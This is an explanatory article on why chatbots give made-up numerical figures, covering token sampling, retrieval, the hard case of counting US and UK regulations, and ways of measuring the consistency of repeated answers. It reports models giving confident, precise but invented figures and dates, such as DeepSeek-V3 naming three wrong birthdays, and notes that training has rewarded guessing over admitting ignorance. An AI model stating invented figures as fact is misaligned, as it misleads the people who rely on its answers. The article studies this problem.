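# Made-up numbers from language models, and how the reliability of their factual recall is measured

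## What does a chatbot do when it is asked for a number?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs trained on a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. People use chatbots to look up facts, and many of their questions have numerical answers, such as the year of a treaty or the number of regulations on a trade. The chatbot often replies with an exact figure. Sometimes the figure is false but worded no differently from a true one, and asking again an hour later may produce a different, equally exact figure. Researchers call such false figures hallucinations, a term that covers any false statement a language model presents as fact.

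### Tokens and sampling

A model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a long number may take several. *MoMaTune* (2026), a paper on fitting models to numerical records, describes two conventions for splitting numbers. In Qwen, Mistral and Gemma 4, every digit is a separate token, so 0.4271 takes six tokens, counting the point. Other models group digits into chunks, so 0.427132 takes only four tokens ("0", ".", "427" and "132"). *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-source GPT models also use chunks, with a separate token for every number of up to three digits. Under either convention, a figure like 1,284 takes more than one token, so the model writes the start of it before the end.

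At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Picking at random, in proportion to the probabilities, is called sampling.

Take an invented question, "How many rules govern X?", where X is some regulated activity. Suppose that the reply has got as far as "There are", that a four-digit number will follow, and that the model writes one digit per token. Its probabilities for the first digit might look like this:

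| First digit | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 | 2% each |

In one run the software draws a 1. The model then computes probabilities for the second digit given that 1, and after a few more draws the reply is "There are 1,284 rules." In another run the software draws a 2 first, so the probabilities for the later digits are different, and the reply is "There are 2,417 rules." Two runs draw the same first digit about 26% of the time, which is the sum of the squares of the probabilities in the table.

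Each remaining digit lowers the probability further. If the 2, the 8 and the 4 had probabilities of 20%, 15% and 12%, each given the digits before it, then the whole figure 1,284 had a probability of 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.12, or about one in 700. A person this unsure would say "a thousand or two". The model could have written that too, but once the reply has begun "There are 1", the most likely continuation is more digits, and the reader sees a four-digit figure with no sign of how improbable it was.

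When a model gives different figures on different runs, its probabilities were already spread over several figures before sampling. A competent model asked how many days a leap year has will put nearly all its probability on 3, then 6, then 6, so sampling produces 366 almost every time.

Operators can narrow the spread with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of one half, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which raises the probability of the 1 in the table from 40% to 62%. At zero, it always picks the most probable token. This should make the answer repeatable, but no more likely to be true than the model's best guess.

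Even a temperature of zero leaves some variation. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on a Qwen model and got 80 different texts. All the runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued a sentence about Feynman's birthplace with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". He traced the split to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result slightly, and on a shared server that order depends on how many requests the machine is handling at once. When he fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

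Queens is in New York City, so both versions of that sentence are true. Numbers leave less room for variation, because changing a digit normally changes the claim. Small differences can also grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, minor rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

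### Three routes to a number

So far the model has produced the figure by itself, from memory. "Memory" is a loose word here, because the model has no table of facts to consult. Training adjusts a great many internal values until the model predicts its training text well. If that text often gave the number of rules on X, the right digits will tend to get high probabilities. If it seldom or never did, the model still produces probabilities, and they favour digits that would be plausible in such a sentence. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, from April 2024, the computer scientist Dilek Hakkani-Tür described models as built to always produce an answer, even on topics missing from their training data. That is slightly too strong, since a model can also write "I don't know", but training and testing have tended to reward guessing.

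A chatbot may instead estimate. To estimate the number of rules in a rulebook, for example, it might multiply 400 pages by about three rules per page to get 1,200. This is reasonable as long as the reply labels the result as an estimate and shows the inputs. However, the inputs may also come from memory, and if they are made up, the estimate is unreliable even when the multiplication is correct.

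The remaining route is to fetch a document, such as an official register of rules, and count the entries. If the document gives a total, the model can copy it. Fetching documents or data for a model before it answers is called retrieval. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* explains that for some tasks ChatGPT writes and runs a program in the Python language, and a program counts reliably provided that it picks out the right items. A model that counts by reading is less reliable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked several chatbots how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In ten trials the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and the answers from Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet included 6 and 7. Those were models of May 2025 and newer ones do better at such puzzles, but the test shows that a model can miscount even with the whole text in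 view.

A chatbot product can move between these routes from one question to the next, and the user may not notice. According to Firebase's *Grounding with Google Search*, a guide for app developers, the Gemini model first analyses the question and determines whether a search could improve the reply. Even with the search tool switched on, the model may reply without searching, and that reply carries no source data. Claude also decides when to search, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT searches automatically when a question "would benefit from current information", and that replies that use search "may include citations". A user who asks about X twice may therefore get a figure from the register the first time and one from memory the second, stated just as confidently.

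Links under a reply are an imperfect clue to whether the chatbot searched the web. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 13,929 answers that 11 search-enabled models gave in March and April 2025. The logs showed no visit to any web page for 15.6% of the answers (34% for Gemini, 24% for GPT-4o), and 30% of the answers cited nothing. Strauss and colleagues counted a citation only when the page appeared in the log, so all the answers without a visit were also uncited. About half of the uncited answers therefore came after a search and half without one, so a missing link told the reader very little about whether the model had searched. These models are now old, and the logs may be incomplete, especially OpenAI's, so the true share of answers given without a search could be lower.

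### Accuracy, consistency and calibration

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, as day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Some researchers instead use the word for any output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. By that definition, a wrong figure that a model repeats accurately from a web page would not be a hallucination.

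The instruction invited the model to abstain, by replying "I don't know" or declining in some other way. Because models can abstain, a single score cannot describe a model. Suppose one model, given 100 questions, answers 55 correctly and 25 incorrectly and abstains on 20. Its accuracy, the share of all questions that it answers correctly, is 55%, and its wrong-answer share is 25%. Another model never abstains and answers 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly. It is more accurate, but it also gives its users 15 more wrong answers.

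Consistency is how often a model gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded, and it is separate from accuracy. If the official register lists 1,312 rules on X, a model that answers "1,240" ten times out of ten is consistent but always wrong. A model that answers "1,312" four times and six other figures once each is inconsistent but right 40% of the time. Someone who asks only once is more likely to get the right answer from the second model, but someone who takes consistency as a sign of truth would trust the first. In the birthday example, the model was neither consistent nor accurate, since it gave three different answers and all were wrong.

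Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%, and about 20% of the time when it is 20%. Most of the answers given with 20% confidence are wrong, but readers have been warned. An answer like "There are 1,284 rules" includes no confidence level, so readers have to judge for themselves how likely it is to be right.

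### Four ways for a figure to be wrong

In the example of the register with 1,312 rules, the figure 1,284 is invented. The model generated it digit by digit from probabilities spread across several possible digits. No document gives that number for X, so a search for its source will find nothing.

The figure 1,240 might be outdated but have been correct two years ago. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, which Mistral's *Search the web* describes as the date when developers stopped collecting its training data. The model has no information about later changes to the rules unless it searches. Searching helps only if it finds a current page, and OpenAI warns that search results can also be outdated.

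If the model replies 3,900, and that is the correct number of separate obligations within the 1,312 rules, it has given a correct figure for a different question. This error is hard to catch because a reader who checks will find 3,900 next to X's name in a reputable source. It is also easy to make, since people disagree about what counts as one regulation.

A miscount happens when the chatbot fetches the right register but counts its entries incorrectly, giving a total of 1,298. The link under the reply leads to the right document, so a reader can find the error only by recounting the entries.

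These faults need different checks. Repeating the question is a fair way to catch an invented figure, which will probably change, but a poor way to catch an outdated figure that the training text repeated many times. Following the link reveals an invented figure or an old page, but not a miscount. A test that marks all four faults as "wrong" measures how often a model fails, but not whether it lacked the fact, had an old version of it, misread the question or miscounted.

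Readers may be slow to run these checks because precise answers can be persuasive. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues. Volunteers judged people who answered geography questions with more digits (20.85 miles rather than 21) to be more confident, and in a price-guessing game they preferred advisers who said $63 to those who said $60. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be precise, such as "September 30" when an honest answer would be "Sometime in autumn".

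It is less clear whether the effect carries over from people to machines. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, told 112 people the shop price of a DVD drive and asked what the retailer had paid for it. When the price came from the retailer, people guessed a cost $8.20 below a round $30 but only $4.70 below a precise $29.75. When a computer program supplied the price, this difference disappeared. Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021), in *When do you trust AI?*, did find an effect for product recommendations from AI. Across five studies, precise figures led to better evaluations, apparently by raising trust, though the effect also depended on how accurate the AI's information was. Readers may treat a chatbot's precise figures as they would a person's because it replies in sentences, while the 2013 program only reported an average. Both papers predate ChatGPT, and neither tested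 a conversation with a modern chatbot.

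## How many regulations are there, and does the question have a right answer?

To check a chatbot's figure, a reader needs a correct figure to compare it with, and for regulations one is often hard to find. A question such as "How many regulations apply to bakeries?" can be interpreted in several ways, each giving a different number.

The number of regulations depends on what counts as one. "A regulation" may mean a whole legal document, a numbered section of it, or a single requirement, such as listing allergens on a label. Some analysts count pages instead, because pages are easy to count. The number also depends on the jurisdiction, since a bakery in Texas has to follow federal, state and local rules, and on the date, since governments keep adding, amending and repealing rules.

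The hardest part is "apply to". Few rules mention bakeries by name. More cover all food businesses, and rules on wages, fire exits and tax cover nearly every employer. A lawyer advising a bakery would count all of these, while a journalist writing about the baking trade might count only the few that name bakeries. The lawyer's count could be many times the journalist's without either being wrong.

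### United States: pages, rules and restrictive words

American federal agencies publish their rules in the Federal Register, a daily journal that also carries proposed rules and notices. General and permanent rules then go into the Code of Federal Regulations. *Reg Stats*, a set of charts from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, uses the Code's page count as a rough measure of how much regulation exists, and the Register's page count as a measure of how much is new or changing.

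*Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) puts the Code at 190,627 pages at the end of 2023, up from 71,224 in 1975. Crews writes for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for less regulation, but the page counts come from the National Archives. The Federal Register's *Category Statistics* list 2,441 final rules (rules that agencies have adopted) for 2025, down from 7,745 in 1980.

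Federal regulation has more than doubled since 1975 if measured by pages of the Code, but has fallen by about two-thirds since 1980 if measured by final rules per year. Both can be true because the Code accumulates rules, so it can keep growing even as fewer are added each year. Rules also seem to be getting longer. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, likewise found that pages in the Register had generally increased while the number of final rules had generally decreased.

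Adding up the rules issued each year does not give the number in force. Crews counts 223,626 final rules since 1976, but many of those amended or replaced earlier rules, and some repealed them. An agency has to follow the same procedure to repeal a rule as to issue one, so a repeal can add one to the year's total.

Counts of pages and documents also give a trivial rule the same weight as a severe one. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University says that pages of regulatory text often differ greatly in content and consequence, so its RegData dataset counts words instead. The software searches the Code for five expressions, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center lists as "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited", and counts each occurrence as one restriction.

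An invented rule might read, "The baker must record the oven temperature every day. Unlabelled flour is prohibited." This method gives a count of two restrictions, which seems right. But it gives only one for "The baker must clean the oven, the mixer and the floor", although a baker might see three jobs there. It also gives one for "This part shall take effect in June", which restricts nobody. Errors like these matter less for comparing totals over many years than for finding out how many duties a particular business has.

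RegData also addresses the problem of "apply to". According to QuantGov's *RegData 5.0 User Guide*, the dataset uses software to estimate, from the text, the probability that each regulation in the Code is relevant to each industry. Suppose one part of the Code contains 200 restrictions and has a 30% probability of being relevant to bakeries. An analyst could count all 200, none (because 30% is less than half), or 60 (30% of 200). All three methods are defensible, and a reader who sees only the final total cannot tell which one was used.

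Even a complete federal count would leave out state regulations. The Mercatus Center's *Mapping Regulatory Restrictions in US States* describes a separate dataset built by searching state codes for the same five expressions.

The FRTracker database is designed to count requirements more directly, by extracting individual obligations from what agencies publish. It found 469 in a single air-pollution rule from the Environmental Protection Agency, according to the June 2026 issue of the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed*. The July issue lists 287 final rules for the month and 3,661 obligations from all the month's publications, not just the final rules. These totals can shift slightly when the database reprocesses its records, according to the same issue.

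### When the unit is the same and the figures still differ

Agreeing on a unit removes most, but not all, of the disagreement. Crews counts 60,917 pages in the 2025 Federal Register. *The week in regulations* (2026), also from Crews's organisation, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, gives 61,461, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration's First Year with RegStats* (2026) gives 61,584. Crews notes that blank pages, skipped numbers and corrections affect such counts, and these may explain the differences. The Center also counts about 2,300 final rules for the year, not 2,441. Its charts of yearly rules run from February to January to match presidential terms, so its total may cover a slightly different year.

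Figures for past years can change too. The Federal Register's *Code of Federal Regulations Total Pages* (2022) listed 152,271 pages for 2005, but the 2023 edition lists 151,973. A model that had memorised the earlier figure would now give an answer 298 pages higher than the official one.

Some of the differences are human mistakes. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's weekly summary lists 19,820 notices for 2025, while the official table has 19,280. Only the second figure fits the official total for the year, so someone probably swapped two digits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's review gives 97,874 Register pages for the first year of Donald Trump's first term, but it dates that year to 2016, when Barack Obama was still president. Trump's first year was 2017, which had 61,314 pages by Crews's count, very close to the 2025 count. Crews reports that Congress has overturned 42 of 107,650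 rules since 1996 and calls this 0.0004 percent, but it is about 0.04 percent.

None of these sources is careless in general, and a chatbot with a search tool might find any of them. If it copied one of these errors, its reply would cite a real source for a wrong number.

### United Kingdom: a count that nearly tripled

The British case is in some ways simpler, because the government set out to list one defined body of law. "Retained EU law" is the EU-derived law that the UK kept when its post-Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020. Since 2024, most of what remains has been called "assimilated law". Ministers wanted to know how much of it there was so they could repeal or reform it, and in June 2022 they published an online list, the dashboard.

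The UK government's *Retained EU law and assimilated law dashboard* (2026) now gives a final total of 6,921 pieces of law. The table combines that figure with those from earlier versions of the page (January 2023, September 2023 and January 2024) and from the government's reports to Parliament, including those for late 2024, early 2025 and late 2025.

| Date | Laws listed | Reason for the change |
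|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 2,417 | First publication |
| January 2023 | over 3,700 | Departments add laws with no clear owner |
| May 2023 | over 4,800 | About 1,080 more |
| September 2023 | 4,994 | 77 more |
| November 2023 | 5,020 | 26 more |
| 1 January 2024 | 6,757 | Departments identify more |
| 23 June 2024 | 6,735 | Departments correct errors |
| 23 December 2024 | 6,901 | Departments identify more |
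| 23 June 2025 | 6,911 | Departments identify more |
| 23 December 2025 | 6,925 | Departments amend their records |
| July 2026 | 6,921 | Final update |

Hardly any of this growth reflects new law. Retained EU law was a snapshot from the end of 2020, and the dashboard keeps repealed laws in its total, so a perfect count would have stayed about the same.

The government badly underestimated how many laws it had missed. In an answer recorded on 21 October 2022, it said it expected to add "over 100" laws (UK Parliament, 2022). Less than three weeks later, *Government finds 1,400 'forgotten' EU laws to ditch under Brexit bill* (Forrest, 2022) reported that officials had found about 1,400 more at the National Archives.

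The National Archives publishes all UK legislation, but that doesn't establish which laws belong in the count. Its reply to a freedom of information request, *Legislation data provided to BEIS BOU*, explains that it gave departments lists of legislation and took no part in deciding which laws went on the dashboard. Cowie (2023), in *Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023*, a briefing for the House of Commons Library, adds that officials sometimes disagreed about whether a law was retained EU law. The dashboard could omit such cases, and only the courts can settle them. The government called its list "authoritative", meaning it was confident about what was on it, but it never called the list "exhaustive".

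The gaps mattered because ministers' original bill would have repealed most retained EU legislation automatically at the end of 2023, unless a minister acted to save it. Cowie notes that when MPs first voted on the bill, the dashboard was missing more than half the laws it would list by summer 2023. Jonathan Jones, a former head of the government's legal service, warned that a law missed by accident would expire. The government later changed the bill so that it repealed only the laws it named.

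The total also depends on whether repealed laws count. The Department for Business and Trade's *Retained EU Law Parliamentary Report* (2024) breaks down the 6,757 laws of January 2024. Of these, 1,369 had been repealed, 39 had been replaced and 62 had expired, which leaves 5,287. Of the remaining laws, 4,524 were unchanged, including 433 financial laws already due for repeal. These figures exclude laws made by the devolved governments and legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

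Politicians mixed up these categories from the start. When Rishi Sunak pledged in July 2022 to review the 2,400 remaining EU laws, Full Fact's *Rishi Sunak pledge to review '2,400' remaining EU laws* (2022) pointed out that only 2,006 were unchanged. That figure is also wrong as a count of remaining laws, because it leaves out amended laws, which are still in force.

Counting documents also makes some reforms look odd. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Assimilated Law Parliamentary Report* (2024), one set of environment and food regulations in 2024 removed 73 redundant laws. That set would add one to a count of the year's new regulations but subtract 73 from a count of the laws in force. Similarly, Armstrong (2024) noted in *The First Statutory Report on Retained EU Law* that in January 2024 the government planned to keep 3,012 retained EU laws permanently, more than it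 had originally thought existed.

### Several valid counts at once

Computer scientists who study search engines call questions like these "count queries". Ghosh, Razniewski and Weikum (2022), in *Answering Count Questions with Structured Answers from Text*, use the example "number of songs by John Lennon". Counting the songs he wrote alone, the songs he wrote with Paul McCartney or the songs he recorded would give different totals. They write that earlier systems returned either a single number, which was sometimes puzzling, or a ranked list of text snippets containing different numbers.

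A companion paper, *Answering Count Queries with Explanatory Evidence* (2022), describes three unusual features of such questions. The candidate answers form a distribution, so a system should not treat all but one as errors. The counts can also be nested, with one containing another. In the British figures, the 6,757 listed laws include the 5,287 left after repeals, which in turn include the 4,524 unchanged ones. Finally, a count usually comes with examples of the things counted, so a system can show some of them.

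Ghosh and colleagues built a system on these ideas. It infers an answer from several passages, keeps the qualifiers that distinguish one count from another, and lists representative examples. In their user studies, the added evidence helped people understand the answer, especially when there were several similar numbers with different qualifiers.

Combining several passages works well when the differences are small errors around one true value. The three page counts for the 2025 Federal Register are all roughly 61,000, which is close enough for most purposes. Combining works badly when the numbers measure different things or come from different years. The average of the first and last British totals is 4,669, which doesn't correspond to any actual count. Picking the most frequent number is also risky. The first total, 2,417, still appears on the dashboard's page in 2026 as part of its history,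 so a chatbot could take the oldest figure from the newest page.

Two chatbots that give different figures for the same regulations may therefore both be right. But the range of valid counts also makes invented figures harder to notice, because almost any four-digit number looks plausible beside the official ones. One way to tell a valid count from an invented one is to ask what it counts and on what date. A reader can check the answer for 5,287, but an invented figure has no real answer, and a chatbot may make one up.

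Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of how accurately chatbots count regulations, so their error rate is unknown. The closest is a test on counting companies' subsidiaries. A question about regulations would have to specify the unit, scope and date. For example, if the question were only how many retained EU laws there were in January 2024, and the expected answer was 6,757, a chatbot that correctly gave the number left after repeals would be marked wrong.

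### What a good reply contains

For retained EU law, a good reply could be short: "The UK government's final list, from July 2026, has 6,921 pieces of retained EU law. This includes laws since repealed and excludes those made by the devolved governments." That gives the unit, scope, date and source. The source is worth including even if the reader is unlikely to check it immediately. The government plans to take the dashboard offline in January 2027 but will keep a downloadable copy of the data, so anyone who knows the source will still be able to check the figure.

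When the question could mean several things, a range helps if the reply explains what each end counts. For January 2024, the reply could say that 6,757 regulations were on the list, 5,287 were left after repeals, and 4,524 were unchanged, which lets the reader choose. "Between 4,500 and 6,800" covers the same range but is a poor answer because it sounds as if nobody knew the number. If a range instead comes from uncertainty, the reply should label it as an estimate.

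There may be no official count for the bakery. The chatbot can ask which country and kind of rule the user means, or choose a meaning and state it. It can also question whether a total is useful. As Crews points out, a short rule may cost more to follow than a long one, so the number of rules is a weak guide to the burden. A baker who asks how many regulations apply probably needs to know which ones, so a list with links would be more useful than a total.

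## How much do answers change when the same question is repeated?

Asking the same question again is a simple way to check a chatbot without knowing the correct figure. This is useful for subjects like regulation, where correct figures are hard to find. Researchers have repeated true-or-false questions, requests for a paragraph of advice, and requests to estimate a number from a food photograph. None of these tests repeatedly asked a model to recall the same figure from memory. A test that repeated counts of companies' subsidiaries comes closer, but most of the evidence on invented figures is indirect.

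### True or false, ten times over

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals. Each hypothesis was that one thing affects another; an invented example is that emotional advertising makes people more willing to buy. The researchers asked ChatGPT whether each hypothesis was true or false and compared its answer with the article's finding. They sent the identical prompt ten times, to GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and to GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

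| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers that were right | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Hypotheses right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses with a mix of right and wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Hypotheses wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |

In 2025, ChatGPT's answer changed at least once in ten repeats for about one hypothesis in eight. Cicek and colleagues report consistent answers for 86.8% of hypotheses, including those ChatGPT got wrong all ten times. SciTechDaily made the problem look twice as big by reporting consistent results for only about 73% of cases, which is the share ChatGPT got right every time. It also quotes Cicek as saying that several hypotheses got five answers of "true" and five of "false".

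ChatGPT was also heavily biased towards answering "true". GPT-5 mini labelled hypotheses that the research had not supported "false" only 16.4% of the time, so it could reach 80% accuracy overall only if these made up less than about a quarter of the total. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least about 75%, with perfect consistency. ChatGPT did little better than that, though Cicek and colleagues compare it with a coin toss, which scores 50%.

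Predicting a study's result from one sentence is also closer to judgement than to recall, unless the model saw the article in training. Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that a published finding can itself be wrong.

Both models are now old, but stronger ones still sometimes answer the same question differently. On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test that repeats easy questions in arithmetic, reading and logic. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on just over 92% of them (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). When models needed to answer a question correctly only once to get credit for it, the top twelve scored between 99.3% and 100%.

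The leading models can evidently answer nearly all these questions, but they occasionally make mistakes. A model that is right 99% of the time on a single try will get ten in a row right only about 90% of the time. The model works out the numbers in the exam and does not have to remember them.

### Advice in prose

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, or about 70 replies per question from each chatbot. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the replies by hand on five criteria, including consistency, which Full Fact defines as giving "materially the same answer" over time and when the wording changes. Replies can therefore be worded differently and still count as consistent.

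Many answers were reliable, and Full Fact describes clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases", including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer at all. Some of the more common errors persisted when the question was repeated. Several models gave a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, and some gave answers that did not reflect a change in a policy or figure. The right answer may also change over ten weeks. If a benefit goes up, for example, a chatbot has to change its answer to stay correct, even though this makes it less consistent.

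CitizenQuery-UK, from the Open Data Institute and its partners, is much larger, but it measures how closely replies match expected answers. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), Majithia, Shinde and colleagues used a language model to write 22,066 questions and answers from pages of the government website gov.uk. They tested seven models on 7,355 questions and four ChatGPT models on 500. Software split each reply into separate claims and checked them against the expected answer, giving a score from 0 to 1.

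The "high levels of inconsistency" that the Open Data Institute said the results revealed were differences in score from one question to the next. Majithia and colleagues report no repeat runs, and they set the temperature to zero. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, because a minority of very poor answers pulled the mean down. It could still get the same scores each time the questions were repeated. The variation between questions matters to the public because nobody can tell in advance which ones will get poor answers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave the false answer that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate required a court order, but the study didn't test whether it would repeat that answer.

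### Numbers estimated from photographs

People with diabetes who inject insulin need to know how much carbohydrate is in a meal, and some apps now ask a language model to estimate it from a photograph. Tim Street, who writes about diabetes technology, made 26,904 such requests for Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, published in April 2026. Street sent each of 13 photographs to each of four models more than 500 times, with the same prompt and at the lowest randomness setting available.

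All four models gave varying answers. Street measured the variation with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the median photograph, it was 2.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8.4% with GPT-5.4, 10.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The worst case was a plate of paella, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates ran from 55 to 484 grams. For someone who takes one unit of insulin per 10 grams, the doses based on the lowest and highest estimates would differ by 42.9 units, which Street calls potentially fatal.

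Asking a model how much carbohydrate a meal contains tests estimation rather than recall. The model can go wrong in recognising the food, judging the portion size or applying a typical carbohydrate content. A person would also struggle to give an exact figure for a paella. Asking for the number of laws on a list is different, because a single figure exists and the model either learned it in training or did not. In both cases, though, the user sees one number and cannot tell from it whether it is typical of the model's answers or an outlier.

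### Why the answer changes

The most familiar cause of changing answers is that the model samples from probabilities spread over several figures. Rewording the question changes those probabilities, because the model computes them from all the preceding text. For example, "Roughly how many rules govern X?" makes a round number more likely than "Exactly how many?" does. Text around the question also changes them. Majithia and colleagues ran the same questions once with a basic prompt and once with three sample exchanges in front. With the sample exchanges, Kimi-K2's average score rose from 0.75 to 0.80, while GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 0.80 to 0.75.

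Asking again in the same chat is a poor test because the first reply is part of the model's input, and the model may copy the figure from it. A new chat gives a more independent answer.

A chatbot that searches the web can change its answer because the web has changed. From February 2026, Full Fact asked several models about doubtful claims just before it published a fact check, and then asked again afterwards. All the models that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window corrected themselves. Grok and one Gemini model also changed their answers to reject a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission, and their replies drew on Full Fact's article. Two other Gemini models still called the image real. In another case, Grok's second reply left out a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but introduced a new error by denying that he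 was mayor. Sampling could also explain some of these changes, but it is unlikely to explain a reply that cites an article published between the two tests.

An answer may also change because the company has replaced the model. Full Fact noted that outsiders cannot tell which version of a chatbot people are using in an app or online. It tested the models through an API, a connection meant for other software, and did not specify an exact version of ChatGPT or Grok. Google objected that the Gemini models in the trial were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims. OpenAI objected that the API differs from the ordinary ChatGPT. Both objections may be fair, and they suggest that two people asking "Gemini" or "ChatGPT" the same question may be using different systems. When an answer changes between March and June, the user cannot easily tell whether the model was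 updated or the answer varied by chance.

Rounding differences like those Horace He found can change an answer even at temperature zero, with the same model, prompt and hardware. They may explain part of the variation in Street's test, but a company's lowest temperature setting does not always switch sampling off, so his results cannot separate the effects of rounding from those of sampling.

### Measuring agreement

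Suppose someone asks a language model ten times how many rules govern X, each time in a new chat. Five replies give 2,417, three give 2,400 and two give 1,284. There are several ways to measure how much the replies agree.

The simplest measure is the share of replies that give the most common answer, which here is 5 out of 10, or 50%. It ignores how the other replies are divided, so the score would also be 50% if five replies gave 2,417 and the other five each gave a different figure.

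Pairwise agreement is the probability that two replies to the same question, picked at random, are the same. If a model is asked a question ten times and answers 2,417 five times, 2,400 three times and 1,284 twice, its replies make 45 pairs. The 2,417s make 10 matching pairs, the 2,400s make 3 and the 1,284s make 1, so pairwise agreement is 14/45, or 31%.

Entropy measures how widely the replies scatter over the groups. If the groups have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is the nat. The three groups contribute 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, for a total of 1.03 nats. Ten identical replies would give zero, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or 2.30. Raising e to the entropy gives a more intuitive number, here 2.8, which means the replies are about as scattered as if the model were choosing between 2.8 equally likely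 answers.

These three measures depend on what counts as the same answer. A computer comparing raw text would put "2,417", "There are 2,417 rules" and "two thousand four hundred and seventeen" in separate groups and wrongly count them as disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping replies by meaning before computing the entropy. For prose, a language model usually does the grouping by judging whether each of two replies implies the other. Some versions weight the groups by the probabilities the model gave to the replies, and others count replies, as in this example.

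Comparing numerical answers requires a decision about rounding. "About 2,400" is a fair way to report 2,417, so the two count as the same answer, while "exactly 2,400" contradicts 2,417. If five of ten replies give 2,417, three give 2,400 and two give another number, treating the 2,400s as rounded produces two groups, of eight and two, instead of three.

| Measure | 2,400 and 2,417 differ | 2,400 and 2,417 count as the same |
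|---|---|---|
| Share giving the commonest answer | 50% | 80% |
| Pairwise agreement | 14/45 (31%) | 29/45 (64%) |
| Entropy | 1.03 nats | 0.50 nats |
| Coefficient of variation | 21% | 21% |

Someone could therefore report from the same ten replies that the chatbot agrees with itself a third of the time or two-thirds of the time, depending on which figures they count as equal. A fixed tolerance, such as treating figures within 1% of each other as equal, only partly solves this. By that rule, 2,400 matches 2,417 and 2,417 matches 2,434, but 2,400 does not match 2,434, so someone still has to decide where one group ends.

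The measure of spread in the table's last row barely changes, because it already reflects how close 2,400 is to 2,417. Nearly all the spread comes from the two replies of 1,284. If those had been 2,410, the coefficient of variation would fall to 0.3%, but pairwise agreement would still be 14/45 with each figure counted separately. Spread is much better suited to quantities like grams of carbohydrate, where a small error does little harm, than to years or telephone numbers.

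A simpler measure of spread is the range, from the lowest reply to the highest, but it tends to widen with more runs because each run is another chance of an outlier. Street's 429-gram range for the paella came from more than 500 queries. Someone who asked five times would probably see a narrower range.

### What a changed answer reveals

When ChatGPT changed its answer in the test by Cicek and colleagues, it usually had little knowledge to draw on, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates for one birthday. The test's figures allow a rough check of this. In 2025 ChatGPT was right 80% of the time overall, and the hypotheses it got right in all ten runs account for 72.9 percentage points of that. The other 7.1 points must come from the 13.2% of hypotheses with mixed answers, so it was right about 54% of the time on those, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The equivalent figure for 2024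 was about 52%.

Varying answers don't show that a model lacks knowledge if the question has several right answers. For example, the number of retained EU laws in January 2024 was 6,757 or 5,287, depending on what is counted. Any measure that groups replies by their figures would record these as a disagreement, even if the model knew both numbers and what each meant. Answers can also vary, without showing a lack of knowledge, because a search found a newer page or an update replaced the model.

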